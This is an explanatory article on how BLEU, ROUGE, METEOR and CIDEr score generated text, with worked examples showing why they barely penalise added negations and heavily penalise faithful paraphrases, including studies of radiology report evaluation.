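# Why word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE fail on negation, paraphrase and word order

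## How do BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores turn matching words into a number?

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are formulas for grading text that a computer has written, such as a translation or a summary. Each one compares the computer's text, called the candidate, with one or more texts that people wrote for the same input, called the references. The score is a number between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100. It depends on how many words and runs of consecutive words the candidate shares with the references, so researchers call these formulas word-overlap or lexical-overlap scores. A group at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) for machine translation in 2002. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation) for summaries in 2004, and two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published METEOR for translation in 2005.

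These scores are old by the standards of the field but still widely used. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. Among papers that dealt only with machine translation, 87.4% used BLEU. In summarisation the usual choices were ROUGE and BERTScore, a newer score that compares words by their representations inside a language model.

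### A stand-in for human judges

Human ratings of translations could take weeks or months, and nobody could reuse that work to evaluate the next version of a system. Developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes had helped. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM (2002), in *BLEU*, offered an "automated understudy" for when human judges were too slow or too expensive.

BLEU judges a translation's quality by its closeness to a professional human translation, and it estimates that closeness by counting shared words and phrases. The IBM group knew that closeness was only a rough measure of quality. A sentence usually has many perfect translations, with different words and word order, so BLEU accepts several reference translations at once. Most test sets supply only one, though, so people rarely use this option, as Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) point out in *DEMETR*,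 a study of translation metrics.

### BLEU

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, where a token is a word or a punctuation mark. Take this invented sentence as the reference:

"the engineer said on friday that this bridge is safe for heavy trucks and will be reopened at noon ."

It has 20 tokens, counting the full stop, and none repeats. That gives 20 single tokens (unigrams), 19 adjacent pairs (bigrams, such as "the engineer" and "engineer said"), 18 trigrams and 17 four-grams.

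BLEU's basic quantity is clipped precision, which Papineni and colleagues call modified precision. For each n from 1 to 4:

pₙ = (candidate n-grams that also occur in a reference, after clipping) ÷ (all n-grams in the candidate)

Clipping limits how many times an n-gram can count as a match to the number of times it appears in a reference. The IBM paper illustrates the need for this with a candidate that repeats "the" seven times, scored against the reference "The cat is on the mat." All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping reduces the precision to 2/7. With several references, the limit is the largest count in any single one. A match counts the same wherever it occurs in the sentence.

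Precision has a second weakness, which is that very short texts do well. Against three full-length references, the candidate "of the" gets a unigram precision of 2/2 and a bigram precision of 1/1. The usual cure would be recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Papineni and colleagues rejected recall because several references may translate one source word in several ways. If one reference has "always", another "invariably" and a third "perpetually", a candidate that crams in all three recalls the most and reads the worst. They used a brevity penalty instead:

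BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference (with several references, the one closest in length). Overlong candidates need no penalty of their own, since every surplus word already enlarges the denominator of the precisions. The whole formula is then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean. The IBM group chose it because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows, so single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average. Stopping at n = 4 gave the best agreement with their English-speaking judges, although stopping at 3 or 5 did about as well.

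The next candidate is the reference without the word "heavy": "the engineer said on friday that this bridge is safe for trucks and will be reopened at noon ." It has 19 tokens.

| n | n-grams in the candidate | not in the reference | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | none | 19/19 = 1 |
| 2 | 18 | "for trucks" | 17/18 = 0.944 |
| 3 | 17 | "safe for trucks", "for trucks and" | 15/17 = 0.882 |
| 4 | 16 | "is safe for trucks", "safe for trucks and", "for trucks and will" | 13/16 = 0.813 |

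The product of the four precisions is 0.677, and its fourth root is 0.907. The candidate has 19 tokens and the reference has 20, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 20/19) = 0.949. The BLEU score is 0.907 × 0.949 = 0.861.

That is far higher than real translations usually score, because the example is a lightly edited copy of a reference. In the IBM experiments, a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two, so BLEU values are not comparable between test sets with different numbers of references. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives the match counts for a real machine-translated sentence about a prisoner's flight. The output was missing the subject and a verb ("which will to Miami, Florida"). It matched on 15 of 18 unigrams, 10 of 17 bigrams, 5 of 16 trigrams and 3 of 15 four-grams,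 which gives a BLEU of about 0.42.

### ROUGE

ROUGE uses the same clipped matches but divides them by the reference's n-grams as well as the candidate's. For a given n:

R = matches ÷ n-grams in the reference
P = matches ÷ n-grams in the candidate
F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Lin's original ROUGE-N was the recall R alone, which suits summaries because the main concern is whether they include the important content. Papers now commonly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the ROUGE figures below are F1 values on plain tokens. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses bigrams. Software packages differ in whether they strip word endings or ignore common words before matching, so the same text can receive different ROUGE scores.

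The sentence without "heavy" has 19 matching unigrams, so precision is 19/19, recall is 19/20, and ROUGE-1 is 0.974. For ROUGE-2, 17 bigrams match out of 18 in the candidate and 19 in the reference, which gives 0.919.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. P is its length divided by the candidate's length, and R is its length divided by the reference's length. Dropping a word doesn't change the order of the others, so the subsequence here is the entire 19-token candidate, and ROUGE-L is 0.974, the same as ROUGE-1. The two scores differ only when the shared words appear in a different order.

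### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix what they saw as several weaknesses in BLEU, above all its lack of recall. They also considered long n-grams an indirect measure of word order and preferred to measure it directly.

METEOR first pairs off single words, each with at most one partner in the other text. It does so in three passes: identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then words that share a meaning in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups synonyms. Where several pairings are equally large, METEOR takes the one with the fewest crossings, if one imagines the two sentences written one above the other with lines between the partners. From the matched words it computes precision P and recall R, and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

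Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

Then comes word order. METEOR sorts the matched words into the fewest possible chunks, where a chunk is a stretch of words that are adjacent, in the same order, in both texts. The more fragments, the larger the deduction:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³
Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

The deduction is at most one half, and reaches that only if no two matched words are neighbours in both texts. Banerjee and Lavie chose these constants by hand after trials on separate data, and said they had not yet tuned them.

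In the sentence without "heavy", P is 1 and R is 0.95, so Fmean is 9.5 ÷ 9.95 = 0.955. The 19 matched words form two chunks, one on either side of the gap. The penalty is 0.5 × (2/19)³, or about 0.0006, and the score is 0.954. Because the fraction is cubed, a few breaks in a long sentence barely lower the score.

### One sentence or a whole test set

The original BLEU gives one score to a whole set of translations. It adds up the clipped matches from all the sentences, then divides by the total number of n-grams in those sentences. The brevity penalty also uses total lengths, so one short sentence among many barely lowers the score.

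Pooling the counts can give a very different score from averaging sentence scores. Suppose the test set has a second sentence with the reference "drivers should expect delays ." and the candidate "drivers can expect delays ." The candidate matches four of five words, two of four bigrams, one of three trigrams and neither of its two four-grams. Because BLEU multiplies these precisions, this decent sentence scores 0 on its own. Averaging that with the bridge sentence's 0.861 gives 0.43. Pooling the counts first gives precisions of 23/24, 19/22, 16/20 and 13/18, a brevity penalty of 0.959, and a BLEU of 0.80.

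Banerjee and Lavie concluded that BLEU scores for single sentences "can be meaningless". Many later programs add a small amount to zero counts ("smoothing") so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero, but the result then depends on the smoothing method. The BLEU values for altered versions of the bridge sentence are all sentence-level. They show exactly how an edit changes the counts, but the same edit in one sentence of a thousand would hardly change the pooled score.

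The IBM group never claimed that BLEU could judge a single sentence. In a footnote, they describe how a fluent "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference happens to read "economy of East Asia". They argued that such mismatches affect all systems alike and cancel out over a large test set with references by different translators, or as they put it, "quantity leads to quality". They therefore accepted the penalty for rewording from the beginning, and most later criticism is about whether it does cancel out.

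BLEU's developers supported it by comparing its scores over whole test sets with human ratings. They took English translations from Chinese by three commercial programs and two people, and had 10 English speakers and 10 Chinese speakers rate a sample from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. These correlations are high, but each rests on five data points, and the two human translators scored well above the programs on BLEU.

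Lin made a similar case for ROUGE using human-rated summaries from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations run by the US government. ROUGE scores agreed well with the human ratings for summaries of a single document and less well for summaries of several documents.

The paper that introduced METEOR reports a correlation of 0.964 with human ratings of whole systems on Chinese-to-English output from 2003, against 0.817 for BLEU. For individual sentences, METEOR's average correlation was only 0.331 on the same data and 0.347 on Arabic. Some of that gap arises because judges often disagree about individual sentences. After an adjustment for differences between judges, the two sentence-level figures rose to 0.365 and 0.403, still far below the system-level result.

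### What the formulas leave out

How much the bridge sentence changes in meaning depends on which word is dropped. Without "this", it means practically the same thing. Without "heavy", the engineer vouches for rather more. Without "safe", the engineer's verdict is gone, leaving only the statement that the bridge "is for heavy trucks". All three candidates have a BLEU of 0.861, a ROUGE-1 of 0.974, a ROUGE-2 of 0.919, a ROUGE-L of 0.974 and a METEOR score of 0.954, because none of the formulas has a term for how much a word matters. Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized BLEU because leaving out a word that carries the content lowers the score no more than leaving out a function word such as "the".

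The formulas also have no term for sentence structure, so they don't capture that "safe" describes the bridge or that the engineer is the one calling it safe. BLEU accounts for word order only through unbroken runs of up to four tokens, ROUGE-L through a common subsequence, and METEOR through the number of chunks, while ROUGE-1 ignores it.

The formulas don't account for contradiction. Replacing "safe" with "secure" gives a BLEU score of 0.858, and so does replacing it with "unsafe", because either way one token fails to match. METEOR can do a little better because its synonym pass may pair "safe" with "secure", but it counts "unsafe" as a non-match, like any unrelated word.

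*Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) lists three failures that follow from these gaps. A text that says the opposite of the reference can score high, because adding a few negations leaves nearly all the words in place. A paraphrase can score low, because it need not share much vocabulary with the reference. An unintelligible text can also score high, because the simplest versions of the scores ignore word order. The paper also reports some small experiments comparing BLEU and ROUGE with a trained language model.

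### Two tests for a score

To test whether a score has such a weakness, researchers damage a text on purpose and measure the effect on the score. They may look for either of two things, so studies of the same score can seem to disagree.

The ordering test checks only whether the damaged text scores below the undamaged one. Karpinska and colleagues built their DEMETR test set for this. Each item contains a reference, a machine translation of reasonable quality, and a copy of that translation with one deliberate error. A metric's accuracy is the percentage of items on which it scores the original translation higher than the copy, with ties counted as failures.

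The size test checks how far the score falls. Sai and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, put the metric and the human ratings on a common scale from 0 to 1 and compared their drops. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that the human ratings came from 15 annotators, who marked on a scale from 0 to 10 how much a given change should move the score. If a change leaves quality the same, the score should not drop. The size test can therefore be used on harmless rewordings, which the ordering test can't assess because neither text is worse.

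DEMETR also measures a metric's sensitivity to an error, which is the drop in score caused by the error divided by the drop caused by replacing the whole translation with an empty text. This makes metrics with different ranges comparable. Sensitivity doesn't take human ratings into account, so it can be used to compare a metric's reactions to a repeated word and a wrong number, but not to determine how large either reaction should be.

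Removing "safe" from the bridge sentence lowers its BLEU score from 1 to 0.861, so BLEU passes the ordering test. But if a reader thinks the sentence has lost its point and takes off six marks out of ten, BLEU's drop of 0.139 is less than a quarter of the reader's, and BLEU fails the size test badly.

The pass showed little anyway. When the undamaged text is the reference itself, it already has the highest possible BLEU, so almost any damage must lower the score. The ordering test is harder when the undamaged text is an independent translation, as in DEMETR. Suppose the candidate has "inspector" where the reference has "engineer". "Inspector" matches nothing in the reference, so changing it to "plumber" changes no count in BLEU or ROUGE, and the metric fails the test because the score stays the same.

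## Why does adding "not" barely lower the score?

High scores for opposite meanings came first among the failures that Kané and colleagues listed, and the formulas show how high those scores are. Here is the bridge sentence with one word added:

"the engineer said on friday that this bridge is not safe for heavy trucks and will be reopened at noon ."

With "not" added, the engineer warns against the bridge instead of vouching for it. Scored against the original sentence, this candidate has a BLEU of 0.866, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L of 0.976, ROUGE-2 of 0.923 and METEOR of 0.995. All five scores are higher than those for the sentence that only omits "heavy".

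### What one extra word breaks

Suppose the reference has L tokens, all different, and the candidate is a copy of it with one extra word that the reference lacks. The candidate then has L + 1 tokens and L + 2 − n n-grams. An n-gram fails to match only if it includes the extra word. When at least three tokens stand on each side of that word, exactly n of the n-grams include it, because it can be the first word of the run, the second, and so on up to the nth. Every other n-gram is a run copied from the reference. Hence

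pₙ = (L + 2 − 2n) ÷ (L + 2 − n)

For the 20-token bridge sentence, the four precisions are 20/21, 18/20, 16/19 and 14/18. Their product is 0.561, and its fourth root is 0.866. The candidate is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty.

ROUGE falls even less. All 20 reference words are still present, so single-word recall is 1, precision is 20/21, and F1 is 40/41. ROUGE-L has the same value, since the longest common subsequence is the whole reference. "Not" splits the bigram "is safe", but the other 18 of the reference's 19 bigrams still match, out of 20 in the candidate. METEOR puts most of its weight on recall, so an extra word barely lowers the score, and the penalty for splitting the match into two chunks is 0.0005.

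The scores don't depend on which word is added. "This bridge is reportedly safe" gets exactly the same BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores as "this bridge is not safe". They measure the size of the edit, and adding "not" is a small edit even though it reverses the meaning.

Unlike the texts in the derivation, real texts repeat words. Repetition can only raise the score, because every run without the extra word still matches, and a run that includes it may also match by chance.

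### The same reversal in a longer text

Adding "not" breaks the same few n-grams however long the text is, so they make up a smaller share of a longer text. The extra word breaks one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four four-grams, an average of 2.5. In a long text of L words, BLEU therefore falls by roughly 2.5 ÷ L, so doubling the length halves the loss.

| Tokens in the reference | BLEU after adding "not" | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
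|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.597 | 0.941 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| 200 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

The first row fits a sentence such as "this bridge is safe for heavy trucks ." The sentence "the bridge is safe ." has only five tokens, and adding "not" puts the new word into every four-gram of the candidate, so sentence-level BLEU without smoothing is 0. This zero is not specific to negation, since "the bridge is reportedly safe ." also scores 0.

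The five-token sentence and the 200-token paragraph equally mislead someone who drives a truck onto the bridge, but their BLEU scores are 0 and 0.987.

### Other ways to reverse a sentence

There are many ways to deny that the bridge is safe. In the next table, only the words "is safe" in the bridge sentence change. ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 in every row.

| Replacement for "is safe" | Is the bridge safe? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
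|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is not safe", "is never safe" | no | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.923 |
| "is reportedly safe" | yes, by report | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.923 |
| "is no longer safe" | no | 0.823 | 0.952 | 0.900 |
| "is by no means safe" | no | 0.785 | 0.930 | 0.878 |
| "is in every respect safe" | yes | 0.785 | 0.930 | 0.878 |
| "is unsafe" | no | 0.858 | 0.950 | 0.895 |
| "is sound" | yes | 0.858 | 0.950 | 0.895 |

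The drop in score here depends on the number of new words, so "by no means" and "in every respect", with three words each, lower the score equally. Spelling also matters a little. Some programs split "isn't" into two tokens, which makes it an insertion (0.866), and others keep it whole, which makes it a replacement for "is" (0.858).

The antonym and the synonym in the last two rows get the same score, as "unsafe" and "secure" did earlier. Replacing one word leaves the length at L and gives pₙ = (L + 1 − 2n) ÷ (L + 1 − n), whatever the new word is. Both candidates score slightly below the sentence with "not", so a developer choosing between systems by BLEU would have a slight reason to prefer "is not safe" to "is sound".

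Deleting a negation can lower the score even less than adding one. Suppose the reference is this line from an imagined chest X-ray report: "no pneumothorax or pleural effusion is seen ." It means that the patient has neither air nor fluid trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Without "no", it means that at least one of them is present. The shortened line is an unbroken piece of the reference, so all four of its n-gram precisions are 1. Only the brevity penalty lowers the score, to e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.867. On a whole test set, BLEU computes that penalty from total lengths, so it disappears if the other candidates are slightly longer than their references.

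A negation can also move to another clause. Suppose the reference is now the version in which the bridge "is not safe for heavy trucks and will be reopened at noon", and the candidate says that it "is safe for heavy trucks and will not be reopened at noon". Both claims are reversed, but the two sentences contain exactly the same words, so ROUGE-1 is 1, the highest possible score. ROUGE-L is 0.952, METEOR is 0.997, and BLEU is 0.787 because several of the longer word sequences no longer match.

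### Why giving rare words more weight doesn't help with "not"

An obvious fix is to weight words differently. CIDEr, a score first developed for image captions, does this by comparing the two texts by the cosine similarity of their weighted n-gram counts. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* describes it as focusing on content words. To weight an n-gram, CIDEr divides the total number of reference texts by the number that contain it and takes the logarithm. An n-gram that occurs in every reference text therefore gets a weight of 0, and a rare one gets a large weight.

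As a simplified example using single words, suppose the eight content words of the bridge sentence ("engineer", "friday", "bridge", "safe", "heavy", "trucks", "reopened", "noon") each occur in 1% of the reference texts, and the other twelve tokens occur in all of them. Each content word then has a weight of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and the other tokens have a weight of 0. Suppose also that "not" occurs in 30% of the texts, which gives it a weight of 1.2, and that "reportedly", "unsafe" and "sound" are as rare as "safe".

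| Edit | Cosine, all words equal | Cosine, rare words heavier |
|---|---|---|
| add "not" | 0.976 | 0.996 |
| add "reportedly" | 0.976 | 0.943 |
| "safe" becomes "unsafe" | 0.950 | 0.875 |
| "safe" becomes "sound" | 0.950 | 0.875 |

Weighting words by rarity greatly increases the penalty for an antonym, which is an improvement, but it increases the penalty for a synonym by the same amount. Negation words are among the most common in the language, so they get low weights, like "the" and "of", and adding "not" now lowers the score less than it did when all words counted equally. Full CIDEr also averages over longer n-grams, and "not safe" is rare enough to carry some weight. But so is "reportedly safe", and CIDEr can't distinguish the two by meaning.

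### "No pneumothorax"

Among documented cases, this matters most in reports on medical images. Much of a report lists what the radiologist looked for and did not find, so a sentence's meaning often depends on a single "no". How serious it is to lose that word depends on the patient. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) treat omitting or flipping "no pulmonary embolism" as critical, their most urgent grade, when the scan was done to check for a suspected blood clot in the lungs. They treat a negative statement that answers no clinical question as routine.

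*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether scores distinguish errors that could change a patient's treatment from harmless variations. It uses 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports, split evenly between the two. A language model rewrote real reports, changing one aspect at a time, and experienced clinicians checked the results. Negation is one of the 12 aspects. One harmful rewrite changes "No evidence of pneumothorax" to "Pneumothorax is present", and one harmless rewrite changes "No pleural effusion is seen" to "There is no definite pleural effusion".

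Reports where a harmful negation change reversed a finding averaged 83.0 on BLEU and 88.7 on ROUGE-L, both out of 100. Reports where a harmless change reworded a finding averaged much lower, at 24.9 and 46.6.

But much of that gap comes from how the pairs were cut. Li and colleagues kept plenty of surrounding text in the harmful pairs, so that the error would be the main difference, and trimmed the harmless ones, often to the changed phrase alone. When the two example phrases are scored without surrounding text, the harmless rewording scores higher, as it should. It shares four words with its reference and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.73, while "Pneumothorax is present" shares one and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.29. If the same harmful change is made in a 100-word report whose other 96 words stay the same, the report's ROUGE-1 is 0.975. The experiment is a fair demonstration that unchanged text hides a reversal,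 but weaker evidence that overlap scores rank reversals above rewordings of the same length. It also has only ten pairs of each kind for negation.

The same caution applies to a result from Lu, Li and colleagues (2026). *Beyond Scalar Scores* used the 400 pairs to test whether any cut-off on a score could separate harmful errors from harmless changes. At the best balanced cut-off, BLEU correctly classified 19% of the harmful pairs and 19% of the harmless ones, while random guessing would get 50% of each. Doing this much worse than chance means that BLEU is responding to a real difference between the two groups, which here is mostly how much text the two reports in a pair share.

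### Overlap scores and radiologists' error counts

Other studies have had radiologists count the errors in candidate reports, then checked whether the scores agree with those counts. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the score and the radiologists rank all reports in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. In the figures below, a positive tau means reports with higher scores tend to have fewer errors.

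The best-known test comes from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating progress in automatic chest X-ray radiology report generation*. For each of 50 chest X-ray reports, they searched a large archive of other patients' reports for the one with the highest BLEU score against it. They repeated the search with BERTScore and with two scores that compare medical content, which gave 200 candidates. Six radiologists then counted the errors in each candidate, sorted them into six types and marked which were clinically significant. The data set is called ReXVal.

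The reports with the best BLEU contained on average 0.81 findings that the reference did not support, compared with 0.48 for those with the best BERTScore and 0.43 for those that matched best on medical terms and the relations between them. Losing a "no" can produce an unsupported finding, but so can mentioning something the reference never discusses, and the counts don't separate the two.

Estimates of BLEU's overall agreement with the ReXVal radiologists vary. *FineRadScore* (2024) quotes a tau of 0.414 from Yu and colleagues, with a 95% interval from 0.156 to 0.635. Corbière and colleagues give 0.35. They set it beside three newer collections:

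| Data set | Candidate reports | Errors counted | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Radiologists with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200, from other patients | all | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert | 624, by three AI models | significant | −0.03 | 0.04 | not given |
| RadPref | 200, by two AI models | significant | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300, with planted errors | significant | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

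On ReXVal, the number of words in the candidate agreed with the radiologists at 0.59, better than BLEU or ROUGE-L. Word count agreed less well on the other three sets, so it can't replace a metric, but there is little reason to trust a score as a measure of accuracy when word count does better.

In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced the RadEvalExpert reports by having three models each write a report on each of 208 X-ray studies. Across all 624 reports, neither BLEU nor ROUGE had a statistically significant relation to the number of significant errors. When they compared only the three reports on the same patient, BLEU did show a weak relation, with a tau of 0.15 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.27. That comparison covers only 89 of the 208 studies, because in the rest BLEU gave at least two of the three reports the same score. Many of the tied scores were probably zeros, since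 a short report may share no four-word run with its reference.

MetricEval-BodyCT is the closest of the four to a controlled test. Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 100 chest or abdomen scan reports three times, planting zero to seven errors in each version. The model left negations alone except where the plan called for an error. Two radiologists, who didn't know the plan, counted the significant errors in every version. BLEU's agreement with their counts was 0.01. The rewriting probably explains much of this, because each study got its own reporting style, such as terse or itemized, and differences in wording between studies would outweigh a handful of changed words. The radiologists also agreed only moderately on which errors were significant (0.40), which limits how well any score can do, but a newer method that asks a language model to match individual findings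 reached 0.45.

None of these four data sets isolates negation. Their error counts combine reversed findings with wrong locations, missed findings and wrong severities, and many of those other errors also involve only a word or two.

As the table of text lengths would predict, one wrong word also lowers BLEU less in a longer report, whereas it adds the same amount to an error count. *RaTEScore* (2024) criticises the ReXVal counts for this, because one error gets the same mark in a single sentence as in twenty. That criticism is reasonable if the aim is to grade a report's general quality, but losing the "no" before "pneumothorax" is almost as serious for the patient when the other nineteen sentences are correct.

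Researchers who evaluate medical reports have responded to this problem in different ways. *RadSight* (2026) drops BLEU and ROUGE because they treat all tokens equally and so miss negation words that reverse a diagnosis. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) warns that small changes in wording can alter a diagnosis, yet BLEU and ROUGE still supply 30% of its ranking score. *ViBMR* (2026), a collection of Vietnamese brain-scan reports, keeps both and adds an F1 score based on clinical labels, such as the side of the body, the abnormal finding or the absence of any abnormality. A program extracts these labels from the generated report and the reference and compares them. If the reference has four labels and a lost "no" makes one of them wrong, three match, one is missing and one is spurious, so the F1 is 6/8 = 0.75. The report's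 other words don't affect this score, so a longer report with the same four labels would lose just as much.

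## Why do faithful paraphrases score low?

The sentence that denies the bridge is safe keeps a BLEU of 0.866 against the original. The next candidate tells a truck driver the same things as the original, in other words:

"speaking on friday , the engineer declared the crossing fit for heavy lorries , which may use it again from midday ."

It has 22 tokens to the reference's 20. The two sentences share very little:

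| n | n-grams in the candidate | n-grams in the reference | shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 20 | 7: "on", "friday", "the", "engineer", "for", "heavy" and the full stop |
| 2 | 21 | 19 | 3: "on friday", "the engineer", "for heavy" |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | none |
| 4 | 19 | 17 | none |

F1 is twice the number of shared n-grams divided by the two sentences' combined n-gram count, so ROUGE-1 is 14/42 = 0.333 and ROUGE-2 is 6/40 = 0.150. ROUGE-L is lower than ROUGE-1 because "on friday" comes before "the engineer" in one sentence and after it in the other. The longest common subsequence can include only one of these phrases, so it has five tokens and ROUGE-L is 10/42 = 0.238.

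BLEU is 0. Its four precisions are 7/22, 3/21, 0/20 and 0/19, and a geometric mean with a zero factor is zero.

### Why rewording costs more than negation

A paraphrase changes words throughout a text, so its score stays low even when the text is long. Adding "not" creates only ten unmatched n-grams of one to four words, so it lowers the score less as the text gets longer.

A rough model shows how fast the loss grows. Suppose the candidate keeps a share q of the reference's words, in the same order, and the replaced words fall at random. An n-gram matches only if all of its words do, so about q of the single words match, q² of the bigrams, q³ of the trigrams and q⁴ of the four-grams. BLEU is then roughly

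(q × q² × q³ × q⁴)^(1/4) = q^2.5

If a paraphrase is as long as the reference and keeps each word in place with probability q, independently of the others, its BLEU-4 score is about q^2.5. That is 0.77 when nine words in ten are kept, 0.41 when seven in ten are kept, and 0.18 when half are kept. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L would be about q. Real paraphrases can score higher or lower than this model predicts, because people tend to keep some phrases whole and move others around.

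In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase every output of four systems that translate videos of signed German weather forecasts into written German. The best system's BLEU fell from 28.2 to 12.7 (out of 100) and its ROUGE-L from 50.3 to 40.5. The other three also lost more than half of their BLEU. By the model above, a system that loses a fifth of its matching words should keep 57% of its BLEU score. The best system kept 45%, and changes in word order may explain the difference. BLEURT, a learned metric, rose slightly for all four systems, which suggests that most of the meaning survived the paraphrasing.

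### What smoothing changes

An unsmoothed BLEU of 0 puts the bridge paraphrase level with a sentence about baking. Smoothing lets the single words and bigrams that do match count for something. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways of doing this. Three of them give these scores on the bridge sentence:

| Smoothing method | Paraphrase | "is not safe" |
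|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.866 |
| count each zero as 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.866 |
| count the first zero as 1/2, the next as 1/4 | 0.062 | 0.866 |
| add 1 to matches and totals for n = 2 to 4 | 0.108 | 0.872 |

The third row uses the rule from the official scoring program of NIST, the US standards institute. The paraphrase's score more than triples from the second row to the fourth, though neither text changes. Under every method, the sentence that contradicts the reference scores at least eight times as high as the one that agrees with it.

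Smoothing helps BLEU compare weak matches with one another. Chen and Cherry took pairs of translations from the 2012 and 2013 rounds of an annual translation competition and checked whether BLEU preferred the same one as the human judges. For translation into English, agreement with the judges, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. When scores were averaged over whole test sets, the choice of smoothing method made hardly any difference. Smoothing keeps the score from falling to zero when there are no matching phrases of a given length, but it doesn't give credit for a paraphrase's different wording.

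### Two published examples

A paraphrase can score low even when it only reorders the reference's words. In *BLEUÂTRE*, Mehay and Brew (2007) compare the reference "Please fill your name in" with the candidate "Please fill in your name". All five words match, but only two of the four bigrams do ("please fill" and "your name"), and no trigram or four-gram matches. Unsmoothed BLEU is therefore 0, while ROUGE-1 is 1, ROUGE-L is 0.8 and METEOR is 0.892.

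To fix this, Mehay and Brew parsed the reference to find which words depend on which, then checked only that each dependent word was on the correct side of the word it depends on in the candidate. "Please fill in your name" then scores a perfect 1. But over 15,242 human-rated pairs, the new score correlated with the average of the fluency and accuracy ratings no better than BLEU did (0.186 against 0.197). Handling movable words correctly evidently helped too little to show among the translations' other errors.

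The other example comes from Callison-Burch and colleagues, who give two translations of an Arabic sentence. The reference says that Iran's Kharazi would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One candidate, from a fully automatic system, never mentions a boycott, and its phrase "in which he stood accused Iran" leaves the king's part unclear. The other gives the whole story but says "will not attend" instead of "boycott". English speakers produced it by choosing among automatic translations of phrases and editing the result.

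| | Garbled candidate | Accurate candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching unigrams | 27 | 24 |
| Matching bigrams | 20 | 19 |
| Matching trigrams | 15 | 15 |
| Matching four-grams | 10 | 12 |
| Adequacy, from two judges (1 to 5) | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Fluency, from two judges (1 to 5) | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |

The candidates are about 30 and 31 tokens long. Without a brevity penalty, these counts give a BLEU of about 0.59 for the garbled one and 0.57 for the accurate one. Callison-Burch and colleagues blame unrecognised synonyms, such as "interfering" for "meddling", but both candidates use "interfering", so that word can't explain the difference in their scores. BLEU gives the accurate one no credit for conveying the boycott in other words and doesn't specifically penalise the garbled one for leaving it out. The counts already include matches from four reference translations.

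### How many correct translations does a sentence have?

BLEU was designed to use several references to cover different wordings, but a sentence can have too many wordings to cover. The bridge sentence has at least six places where the wording can vary: four verbs could replace or include "said", and there are three adjectives for "safe", four names for heavy trucks, three ways to say "reopened", three for "noon" and three positions for "on friday". These combine into 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 sentences, and none has the structure of the paraphrase at the head of this section.

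In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) estimated how many English translations a real sentence can have. For 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, about 24 words long on average, annotators typed in English equivalents of short phrases and combined these into equivalents for longer and longer stretches. Each sentence took one annotator two to two and a half hours. When all the annotators' work was merged, the median Arabic sentence had 21 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence had 26 billion. Not all of them are good English. At least one of three judges found 90% of those closest to actual translations grammatical.

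Even these collections missed many valid translations. When Dreyer and Marcu compared them with translations that professionals had produced independently, they had to edit about 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese to reach the nearest translation in the collection. About half of those edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", "this" for "that", or a different spelling of a name. The rest were real differences in wording.

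In their paper, human raters gave professional translations about 95 out of 100, but with one reference the same translations had a BLEU of 40 for Arabic and 28 for Chinese. With three references, BLEU rose to 59 and 46, still far below the human ratings.

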